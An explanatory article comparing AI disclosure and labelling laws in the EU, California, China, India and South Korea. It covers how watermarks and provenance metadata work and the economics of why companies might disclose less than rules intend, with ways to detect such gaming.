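# How companies game inconsistent disclosure and labelling rules, and what this means for AI

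## What do AI disclosure and labelling rules require, and where do they differ?

AI disclosure rules are laws and codes that make companies tell people something about an AI product, for example that a picture came from a machine, that the voice on a helpline is a chatbot's, or how a developer trained and tested a model. Any such rule is a disclosure mandate, whatever form the information takes. A labelling mandate is a disclosure mandate that requires the information to accompany the product itself, like the ingredients list on a jar. Governments have used both for food, medicines and loans for decades, but AI labelling mandates are newer. China's took effect in September 2025, South Korea's and India's in early 2026, Utah's in May 2026, and the European Union's and California's on 2 August 2026. These mandates overlap a good deal, but their requirements differ.

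Suppose an advertising agency uses an AI video generator to make a clip in which a famous actor praises a face cream, though the actor never said those words. The agency posts the clip on social networks in the EU, California and China.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the company that supplies the generator (the provider) must put a machine-readable mark in the file and make available a way to detect it. The agency that uses the generator (the deployer) must tell viewers that the clip is artificial by the time they first encounter it, in a form they can see or hear without a tool. The Act places no duty on the social network.

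California's marking statute mainly regulates the generator's maker, which must embed a hidden mark and offer a free tool that reads it. The statute places no duty on the agency, though other laws on advertising or on a person's likeness may. It also doesn't require anyone to put a visible label on the clip. From 1 January 2027, large social networks will have to check for the hidden mark and show users what they find.

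In China, the AI generator's provider must add a visible notice to the video and a hidden one to its metadata, the uploader must declare that the clip is synthetic, and the platform must check the metadata and add its own notice. Viewers of the same clip therefore see a label from the provider in China and one from the advertiser in Europe, but may see none in California.

### How the marks work

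A visible label is any notice that a person can perceive without tools, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence. A hidden mark is a signal for software and comes in two main forms.

One is metadata, the descriptive information that a file carries alongside its picture or sound. The best-known version is Content Credentials, a record of where a file came from and how someone changed it. It uses a format from the industry coalition C2PA and has a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The record can be detailed and exact, but it is easy to lose because a screenshot or a careless upload does not preserve it.

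The other form is a watermark, which is embedded in the content itself as a faint pattern in the pixels or sound wave, or as a statistical bias in word choice. A watermark usually carries less information than metadata but can survive when the metadata is lost. A detector reports only whether content carries a given provider's hidden mark. If it finds none, a person or another company's model may have made the content, or somebody may have removed the mark.

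Text is especially hard to label because pasted text carries no metadata. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A watermarking system feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that gives each candidate a random-looking score, then favours high-scoring candidates in a way readers don't notice. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

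Editing weakens a text watermark. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calculated by how much in the simplest case, where an editor replaces a random share δ of the tokens. Each token's evidence depends on that token and the *h* tokens before it, so the share of evidence that survives is (1 − δ)^(h+1). Google's SynthID-Text generally uses four preceding tokens, so replacing one token in ten leaves about 59% of the signal. A detector then needs nearly three times as much text for the same confidence, because the length it needs grows with the inverse square of the surviving share. Predictable passages are hard to watermark at all, because the model has hardly any alternatives to choose between.

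### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the EU's transparency duties. Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents must build them so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and make them detectable as AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. Deployers must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to label text does not apply if a person reviewed the piece and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

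The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how far these duties reach. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines interpret "deepfake" broadly, covering realistic content if it shows something that could plausibly exist and would pass as authentic, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An AI image that makes a product look better than it really is therefore needs a label, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

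The guidelines also exclude source code (including comments), single words, captions, spelling corrections and translations from the marking duty, but not summaries. Technical output that stays inside a company can go unmarked under strict conditions. The duty applies to open-source generators and to companies outside the EU that put a generator on the EU market. It also applies to companies outside the EU whose output people in the EU use, unless that use was unforeseeable or unauthorised. A private person who posts a deepfake for non-commercial reasons does not have to label it, and neither does a company that commissions an advert and leaves every decision about AI to the agency.

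The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that companies had lobbied over, gave providers of generators already on the market a few extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add marks. That date has passed, so the same duty now applies to old and new systems. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

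The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but leaves the method open. A voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out the method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section for providers and another for deployers, who can use an optional EU icon as a label, according to the page that introduces it. Companies may sign either section or both.

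Signatories that provide generators must normally use two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, text of about that length could be too short for a firm verdict after light editing. The code allows signatories to restrict access to text detectors for now, so long as verified experts keep access, and it requires watermark detection to work across providers by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, observed that in mid-2026 fact checkers still had to upload an image by hand to each company's own system.

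Signing the code is not a safe harbour, and the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities can still investigate what a signatory has built. Companies can legally refuse to sign, but the European Commission expects those that do to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and warns them to expect more requests for information.

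### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it took effect in August 2026. Eight weeks later, the state replaced much of it with SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and applied immediately. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the August version, which covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer users the option of a visible label. Both provisions are gone, and the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that the public in California can access.

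The state bill SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) requires a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file that the provider's AI system creates or more than trivially alters. Cropping, resizing and adjusting brightness count as trivial. The requirement does not cover text. The mark must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also fit recognised industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

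Each provider must also run, or send users to, a free public verification tool that accepts uploads and links and that other software can call. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Video games whose content does not come from users are exempt, and systems whose main function is to assist people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. Falsely claiming that a system is assistive technology carries a penalty of $50,000 a day.

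The rules extend to other companies in stages. From 1 January 2027, under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data (information about where content came from and how it changed), show it to users, and not knowingly remove it. They can ignore any mark that does not fit a widely adopted standard. From the same day, websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer generators that do not add the hidden mark. From 2028, under *AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025), makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that their new devices embed a record of the device and the time of capture by default, as evidence that a photograph or recording is genuine.

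### China, India, South Korea and other American states

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which its internet regulator and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. Providers must add a visible label where output could mislead people, as with cloned voices, generated faces and realistic scenes. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata of every generated file. Platforms label uploads as synthetic if the metadata confirms it, "possibly" synthetic if only the uploader says so, and "suspected" synthetic if the platform merely finds traces of generation. Providers may supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but they must keep a record for at least six months.

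India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people make realistic synthetic audio, images or video must label the output prominently and embed permanent metadata where feasible. The largest social networks must ask uploaders to declare such content and use technical means to check their declarations. A company that fails to comply risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which is a bigger threat to a large platform than most fines.

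South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that the product uses AI and to label the output. A machine-readable label can be enough for ordinary output, but realistic fakes need a notice that people will clearly recognise. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government promised at the outset not to impose any fines for at least a year.

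The United States has no federal standard for marking AI content. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) reports that Utah's law resembles California's but protects companies that adopt reasonable safeguards, and that Washington's similar law will take effect on 1 February 2027. Faegre Drinker notes that Britain has no equivalent marking duty.

| | Whom it binds | Media | Visible or hidden | Detector | Main exemptions | Penalty |
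|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers; professional deployers | Text, image, audio, video | Hidden from providers; visible from deployers on deepfakes and some text | Yes | Minor editing, translation, code, private posters | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| California | Providers; large platforms and model hosts from 2027; device makers from 2028 | Image, audio, video | Hidden; platforms display what they find | Yes, free and public | Some video games; assistive technology until 2029 | $5,000 per violation per day |
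| China | Providers, platforms, uploaders | Text, image, audio, video, virtual scenes | Both | No public tool; platforms check metadata | Visible label at user's request | Under existing laws |
| India | Services that create or host content | Image, audio, video | Both | No public tool; largest platforms verify declarations | Routine editing, accessibility | Loss of immunity |
| South Korea | Companies offering generative AI | All generated output | Either; clear notice on realistic fakes | No | Obvious or internal use | Up to 30m won |
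| Utah (Washington similar from 2027) | Generators, platforms, device makers | Much as in California | Hidden | Platforms let users view provenance data | Safe harbour for reasonable safeguards | Utah: $5,000 plus $2,500 fee, per violation per day |

### Rules about documents

These rules all apply to content or conversations. Other rules require developers to publish or file documents about the model itself. A company can fully comply with one set of rules and break the other.

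- The EU's AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data.
- For the most capable models the Act adds duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 code of practice turns those into written safety frameworks and model reports for the EU's AI Office.
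- California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they trained on.
- California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

### What a company can choose

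The gaps between the marking laws leave some decisions to companies. A provider can watermark text in the EU but not in California. It can leave visible labels to its customers, because the EU requires only a machine-readable mark from providers and California no longer requires a visible one. In the EU, the mark need only identify a file as AI-generated, whereas California also requires the version number and the date. A provider can also rely on the phrase "technically feasible", which appears in both laws. By Faegre Drinker's reading, cost alone does not excuse a provider in the EU, but authorities consider it when deciding what is proportionate.

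In what follows, gaming means satisfying or escaping a rule while knowingly defeating its purpose, so using such a gap is not in itself gaming. California's legislature left text out of the marking duty, so a company that leaves text unmarked there does not defeat the rule's purpose. Marks can also be missing because robust marking costs money, because the rules are confusing and have changed twice in California since 2025, or because ordinary processing unintentionally destroys metadata. The definition depends on the company acting knowingly, which is the hardest part to prove.

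Forum shopping, one of three strategies that recur wherever disclosure rules diverge, means choosing the regulator, jurisdiction, standard or certifier that a company expects to be least demanding. Moving a head office does little to avoid the marking laws, because the EU's applies where people use the output and California's depends on whether the public there has access. Companies can still choose which code or technical standard to follow and where to launch a product.

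Minimal compliance means doing the least that a rule's wording can be read to require. To use the EU exception for text under human review, for example, a publisher could have an editor click "approve" on two hundred machine-written articles in one morning and call that editorial control. Faegre Drinker says that routine or pro forma review is not enough, but an inspector would have to find out how carefully the editor had reviewed the articles.

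A lowest-common-denominator format is the least informative format that a company expects to be acceptable under every relevant rule. For example, a social network might put the caption "may include AI-assisted elements" on every clip it suspects of using AI, whether the clip shows an invented actor or a real wedding with improved lighting, and hope that no regulator objects. A company can also design one format to meet the strictest rules it faces, with China's visible label, California's detailed metadata and Europe's watermark in the same file. Both approaches produce a single worldwide version, but only the second gives viewers useful information.

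## What does a company gain by disclosing less than a rule intends?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that if sellers can prove how good their products are, and buyers treat silence as bad news, all but the worst sellers will disclose voluntarily. This process, which economists call unravelling, would make most disclosure mandates unnecessary. If it worked for AI-generated content, companies would gain little from the gaps between the EU's, California's and China's rules, because customers would assume the worst about anything without a label.

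Suppose many sellers offer products that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers will pay one euro for each point of quality they expect. At first nobody discloses, so buyers expect the average and pay €50. Any seller whose product is above average can then earn more by proving its quality. Once those sellers disclose, the average among the rest falls to 25, so sellers with quality above 25 also have a reason to disclose.

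| Round | Quality of silent sellers | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | €50 | Sellers above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | €25 | Sellers above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | €12.50 | Sellers above 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | €6.25 | Sellers above 6.25 |

After *n* rounds, only sellers with a quality below 100/2ⁿ are still silent, so after seven rounds only those below 0.8 remain. In the end, only a seller with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. None of these sellers needs to care about transparency, because each one discloses to stop buyers from grouping it with worse products.

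Yet industries often fight disclosure rules. In 1998, the National Restaurant Association opposed requiring all restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, although by this logic only the dirtiest had anything to lose.

### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. Suppose that proof costs €10. A seller that discloses gets its quality minus 10, and a silent seller gets half the quality of the best silent seller. A seller at the dividing line, *t*, gets the same either way, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2 and *t* = 20. Every seller below 20 stays silent and gets €10, and buyers can't tell a 19 from a 1. In *Disclosing to informed traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021) found a similar pattern in a model of a manager who faces investors with different information. Under certain conditions, the manager discloses only sufficiently good news.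 They also found that a mandate can make managers volunteer more, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure do not always replace each other.

It also stops if some buyers don't ask why a seller is silent. Suppose a quarter of buyers assume any undisclosed product is average and worth €50, the rest reason correctly, and the price reflects the mix. The dividing line is then at *t* = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × *t*/2, which again gives 20. These naive buyers protect sellers of poor products as much as a €10 disclosure cost does. If half of buyers are naive, the line rises to 33.

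Real people do seem to be naive in this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it before a receiver acted. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be less suspicious withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence implies.

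For AI labels, the main obstacle is that many buyers dislike what the label reveals. This dislike would not stop unravelling if photographers could easily prove that their pictures were real, because they would do so and viewers would assume that any picture without proof was artificial. Few can do this yet, though California's 2028 rule for cameras and phones should help. Until proof of human origin is common, a labelling mandate requires the sellers whom buyers like least to identify themselves, while they lose little by staying silent. The label can also reduce demand for content that is just as good as human-made content, so even a company with an excellent product has a reason to leave it off.

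### What an "AI-made" label costs

Labelling content as AI-generated makes people slightly less likely to believe it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false, in versions written by people or by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for the label "False". It had the same effect on true and false headlines, and on ChatGPT's headlines and human-written ones mislabelled as AI-generated.

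The second experiment explains part of the penalty. The label had no significant effect on participants who were told that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Participants who got no explanation reacted about as strongly as those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. A publisher that uses AI lightly therefore has a commercial reason to explain how it used AI instead of only applying a label.

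Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, repeated the belief test on a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the paid volunteers in most such experiments. Participants read a BBC-style article about universal basic income. Crediting ChatGPT in a closing line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but not less supportive of it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as the public gets used to the technology. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that labels did not make messages less persuasive, so someone who uses AI for political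 messages may have little reason to hide it.

Trust in the person or company behind the content falls by more. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found in thirteen experiments that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not, mainly because the work seemed less legitimate. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the effect sizes. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Unlike in the headline experiment, softer explanations did not remove the penalty, and trust fell even when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory,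 so a law that makes everyone disclose does not remove the stigma by itself.

The largest losses from disclosure are in advertising. Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and colleagues at New York University and Emory University tested banner adverts for a beauty product on Google's display network. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, adverts that AI had created from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, but telling viewers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* specifies that the 31.5% is also relative to the unlabelled human advert. So if the human advert got 1,000 clicks, an AI advert would get up to 1,190 without a label and about 685 with one. For an advertiser that has already chosen AI, the label would therefore reduce clicks by about 42%. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual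 Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), a summary by the economics consultancy where Ghose is a senior consultant, gives both the 19% and the 31.5% as upper limits, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

*AI in disguise* analyses more than 16 billion views of adverts from over 7,000 advertisers on one display platform. Adverts with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the images did not look like AI. Part of AI's value to an advertiser therefore depends on viewers not noticing it, so a visible label, which is designed to make them notice, could reduce that value.

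In some settings an AI label helps attract enquiries. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales platform in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025, where cars cost about $62,000 on average. Shoppers saw short summaries of customer reviews that covered either strengths and weaknesses or strengths only, with no label, an "AI-Generated" label or a "Human Editor-Generated" label. On balanced summaries, the AI label raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97% of cases but halved purchases, from 0.10% to 0.05%. Those purchase rates rest on 70 sales without the label and 38 with it, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers' explanation is that shoppers believed the AI had read a great many reviews, and so took its praise and criticism more seriously.

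The AI label did not reduce purchases on summaries that listed only strengths, where the rate was 0.12% with or without the label. A platform that has to label its summaries could therefore protect its sales by deleting the criticism, which would fully comply with the labelling rule but leave customers less informed than before.

Findings on how AI labels affect social media engagement are mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other studies in which engagement fell, and warns that this could discourage disclosure. However, MediaPost reported in 2026 that 73% of Gen Z and millennial consumers thought clear disclosure in adverts would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference. The field data on clicks is better evidence because it records what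 people did rather than what they predicted.

These losses mostly fall on the advertiser or publisher that uses the content. The company that supplies the generator loses out only if customers move to a rival whose marks are easier to avoid. It loses almost nothing from audience reaction when a mark is hidden and nobody displays it, but that will change in California once platforms have to display the mark.

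### Why patchy labelling helps unlabelled content

If a feed has 100 realistic pictures, 50 of them made by AI, and none is labelled, a viewer who can't tell them apart should give each picture a 50% chance of being artificial. If companies label 40 of the AI pictures, only 10 of the 60 unlabelled pictures are artificial, so the chance for an unlabelled picture falls to one in six. If they label 48, it falls to one in 26. The more widely others comply, the more an unlabelled AI picture benefits from the assumption that it must be real. This is the opposite of the markets that Grossman and Milgrom described, where buyers take a seller's silence as a bad sign.

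Experiments have found this effect, though it is small. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. For two of the three groups, they labelled three of the six AI images. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, and the study had too few participants to show whether the two differ. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines and found none.

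Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found signs that people rely too heavily on labels. Their 1,354 participants rated true and false claims shown with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as lawmakers hope, but also less likely to believe true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. This helps people who put misleading captions on real photographs, which AI labelling rules do not cover.

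Patchy labelling also hurts honest sellers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text mainly when they believe that some of what they see is AI-written and some is not. Shoppers on Amazon can't verify who wrote a book, so they may suspect any title, including ones written by people. A company that leaves off the label keeps its sales, while human authors share the distrust.

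### When under-disclosure pays

A company gains from disclosing less than a rule intends if:

cost avoided > (chance of punishment × cost of punishment) + (chance of exposure × loss of reputation)

A company that discloses less avoids the loss of clicks, sales or trust that a label would have caused. It also saves on compliance, including engineers' time, legal advice or, for a social network, the computing needed to check every upload. These savings can be large for an advertiser, but for a company whose audience doesn't mind AI, they may be little more than the price of some software.

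The first product on the right is the expected penalty. A company is punished only if an authority notices the problem, decides to act and wins its case, so the chance of punishment is the product of three probabilities. The penalty varies widely between jurisdictions. In South Korea, where the government is not yet imposing fines, a company that ignores the rule risks only its reputation, while California's penalty of $5,000 a day adds up to about $1.8 million for a single violation that lasts a year.

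A company that no regulator has investigated can still lose its reputation, because a journalist, a rival or a researcher can expose it. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust in someone whom a third party exposes than in someone who discloses. Hiding can still be better for the company, because disclosure is certain to reduce trust and exposure may never happen. If a company would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, hiding is better on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. Schilke and Reimann argue in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with a mandatory policy, but only if organisations enforce it strictly.

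A vague rule can make it profitable to leave off a label, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that adding a label would cost an advertiser €60,000 in profit. Leaving it off carries a 4% chance of a scandal costing €500,000, which is an expected cost of €20,000, and the likely fine if the advertiser is punished is €1 million. Under a clear rule, the authority has a 20% chance of noticing the missing label, a 50% chance of acting if it notices and an 80% chance of winning if it acts. The chance of a fine is therefore 8%, and the expected fine is €80,000. The total expected cost of €100,000 is more than the €60,000 saved, so the advertiser adds the label. If the rule is vague enough to cut the authority's chance of winning to 30%, the expected fine falls to €30,000 and the total expected cost to €50,000, so it is more profitable to leave the label off.

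Vagueness probably lowers the other terms too. Authorities with few staff tend to choose cases they can win, so they are less likely to act when a rule is vague. A company that can point to a plausible reading of "technically feasible" or "editorial control" may get a smaller fine, and the public may forgive a dispute over wording more easily than an obvious breach. But a cautious company may label everything because it can't tell what a vague rule covers, and viewers then learn little from any one label.

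### How to tell gaming from cost, confusion and technical failure

Meeting the condition gives a company an incentive to cheat but doesn't show that it has cheated. Many companies comply even when they could profit from cheating, and others leave labels off by mistake. Outsiders can't tell from a missing label alone whether the omission was deliberate, but researchers can narrow down the cause by checking four things about the company's behaviour.

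One way to tell whether a company is deliberately disclosing less is to check whether its behaviour differs by jurisdiction. If a generator adds a watermark for users in Germany but not for those in a country with the same rule and a weaker regulator, the watermark evidently works, so technical failure can't explain its absence. Confusion is also unlikely, since the company understood the requirement well enough to meet it in Germany. Cost remains a possible explanation, because a company with a small budget might begin where fines are highest. The comparison is only fair if the rules require the same thing. MediaPost reports that an industry framework lets advertisers in the United States choose between a sparkle icon and a text label, while those in the EU face stricter rules under Article 50. An advertiser that discloses more in the EU than in the United States may therefore be complying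 in both places.

Researchers can also look for bunching, an unusual pile-up of products just on the favourable side of a legal threshold, as economists have done with food recipes and warning labels. The EU's code of practice sets one such threshold, a 200-token minimum for watermarking text. If a chatbot's answers varied smoothly in length before the code and clustered at around 190 tokens afterwards, the company would almost certainly have been aiming to stay below the threshold, because confusion and technical failure would scatter answers on both sides. Bunching does not prove that the company defeated the rule's purpose. Users might prefer shorter answers, and a recipe with slightly less salt is healthier whatever the manufacturer's motive.

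Timing offers further evidence, especially where a rule takes effect long before anyone enforces it, as in South Korea. If a company's labels improve sharply in the week when fines begin, the expected penalty has changed but the technology and the legal duty have not. However, regulators often publish guidance around the same time, which would produce the same jump by clearing up honest confusion. Researchers can separate the two effects if the guidance and the fines arrive on different dates. They should also allow for the months engineers need to build a marking system, since a company that started work when the law passed might finish at about the time enforcement begins.

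When a company says it can't comply for technical reasons, the most useful check is whether it already does the same thing elsewhere. If a provider marks every image from its consumer app but none from the same model when it sells access to businesses, it can't credibly claim that marking is infeasible. Extending a working system is also usually cheaper than building one, which weakens the argument that marking costs too much, though that argument can still hold if the mark slows the model or damages the output. The two cases have to be similar, since a company that can watermark images may still struggle with short text.

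Each of these checks rules out some innocent explanations but not others, so a company that fails several is much more likely to be gaming the rules than one that fails only one. Even then, outsiders can only infer that the company acted knowingly. Internal messages can show this directly, but they usually become public only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a whistleblower.

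## When does a company build one version for every market?

A company that sells one product under several disclosure rules can make a separate version for each market, build a single product to the strictest rule and sell it everywhere, put a lowest-common-denominator format on everything, or stay out of the market with the most demanding rule. The cheapest option depends mainly on how many sales the company would lose by adding a label and how much it costs to maintain another version.

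### The price of an extra version

In this invented example, a company earns a yearly profit of €100 million in market A, €60 million in B and €40 million in C. Market A requires a visible label and a hidden mark, B requires only a hidden mark, and C requires neither. A visible label reduces profit by 5% in any market where it appears, because it puts off some buyers, and a hidden mark reduces profit by 1%. Each version after the first costs €3 million a year in engineering, testing and legal review.

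| Choice | Labels and marks (€m) | Extra versions (€m) | Total cost (€m) | Lawful everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest product everywhere | 12 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Three versions, one per market | 6.6 | 6 | 12.6 | Yes |
| Two versions: both in A, hidden mark only in B and C | 7 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Hidden mark only, everywhere | 2 | 0 | 2 | No, breaks A's rule |
| Leave A, hidden mark in B and C | 1 | 0 | 101, including A's lost profit | Yes |

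Two versions are the cheapest lawful choice. Customers in C get a hidden mark that no law there requires, because removing it would save €0.4 million but require a third version costing €3 million. They don't get the visible label, because extending it to B and C would cost €5 million in lost sales. A company therefore has a reason to extend a requirement to markets that lack it whenever that costs less than making another version, which will often be true of hidden marks and often untrue of visible labels.

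If an extra version cost more than €5 million, the company's cheapest lawful choice would be to sell the strictest version in every market. If it cost less than €0.4 million, the company would make all three versions.

The company could break A's rule by leaving off the visible label and using hidden marks in every market. This costs €8 million less than the best lawful choice, so the company gains if the expected penalty is below €8 million. The saving is larger when separate versions are expensive. If the best lawful choice costs €12 million, the company gains by breaking the rule unless the expected penalty is at least €10 million.

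A vague rule gives the company an option between compliance and open breach. Suppose A's law requires a "visible" label but doesn't specify its size, and the company designs a small grey icon that costs only 1% of profit because few people notice it. Putting the icon and the hidden mark on everything costs €4 million. Confining the icon to A would cost €6 million because the company would need a second version. So the company uses the weak icon worldwide, whereas it would have used a proper label only in A. People in B and C see a label that their laws don't require, but it tells them very little.

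The example probably understates the cost of a worldwide label. In A, every rival has to label too, so customers who dislike labels can't switch to an unlabelled product. In C, rivals can leave labels off, so a company that labels there voluntarily may lose far more than 5%.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. It describes how EU rules come to govern products sold in other parts of the world without any treaty, because companies find it easier to follow the EU's rules everywhere. She gives five conditions:

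- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital.
- The product is "non-divisible", meaning that the company gains more from one standard than it would save by using laxer ones where it could.

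The last condition is a more general form of the €5 million threshold. A product can be non-divisible for legal or technical reasons, or because a single production line is cheaper. A state's rule can also have this effect. In 2016, several large food manufacturers put Vermont's label for genetically engineered ingredients on packages across the United States.

Article 50 of the AI Act meets some of these conditions easily. The EU is a large market, a provider can't escape the duty by moving its head office, and the duty is stricter than California's for text. Enforcement is harder to judge, because the duty has applied only since August 2026. Whether AI output is divisible depends on the kind of mark and on how the company delivers its model.

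While the EU AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU regime would spread, both through companies' products and through other governments copying the law. They thought the effect on products was especially likely for large American technology companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022). He expected little effect abroad on systems that companies adapt to one place or one client. But he did expect the Act's transparency rules for chatbots to lead to disclosure on most websites and apps worldwide, because a line saying "you are talking to a machine" costs companies little to add and most people already know they are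 talking to one.

Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, suggested in August that Article 50 and California's AI Transparency Act were creating "a de facto global standard". That is plausible for hidden marks in images, audio and video, but less so for visible labels, which California's law no longer requires from providers.

### What websites did after the GDPR

The best evidence on how companies behave under diverging rules comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to websites outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A website can usually tell a visitor's country from their internet address, so it can show different pages in different countries.

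In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2019), Rob van Eijk, Hadi Asghari and colleagues tested whether websites treat visitors from different countries the same way. They ran automated visits to 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from each of 18 countries and recorded whether a cookie notice appeared and what it looked like. About 40% of the sites had one. The site's domain ending, such as .de or .ca, explained a good deal of the variation in notices and the visitor's location explained little, so most sites seemed to follow one set of rules for everybody.

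The exception was .com sites, which showed different notices to visitors inside and outside the EU. A site with a national domain mostly serves one country, so it gains little from a second version and has few foreign visitors who might be annoyed by a single one. The choice matters for companies with customers on several continents, and they are more likely to use .com. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than its main result suggests. It also measured only the notices, and a site can show everyone the same banner while handling their data differently.

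In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They recorded each site's requests to third parties, the outside companies whose code a page loads for advertising, analytics and similar services. Websites cut these requests substantially, including websites that the GDPR did not bind. The cuts were larger among less popular sites.

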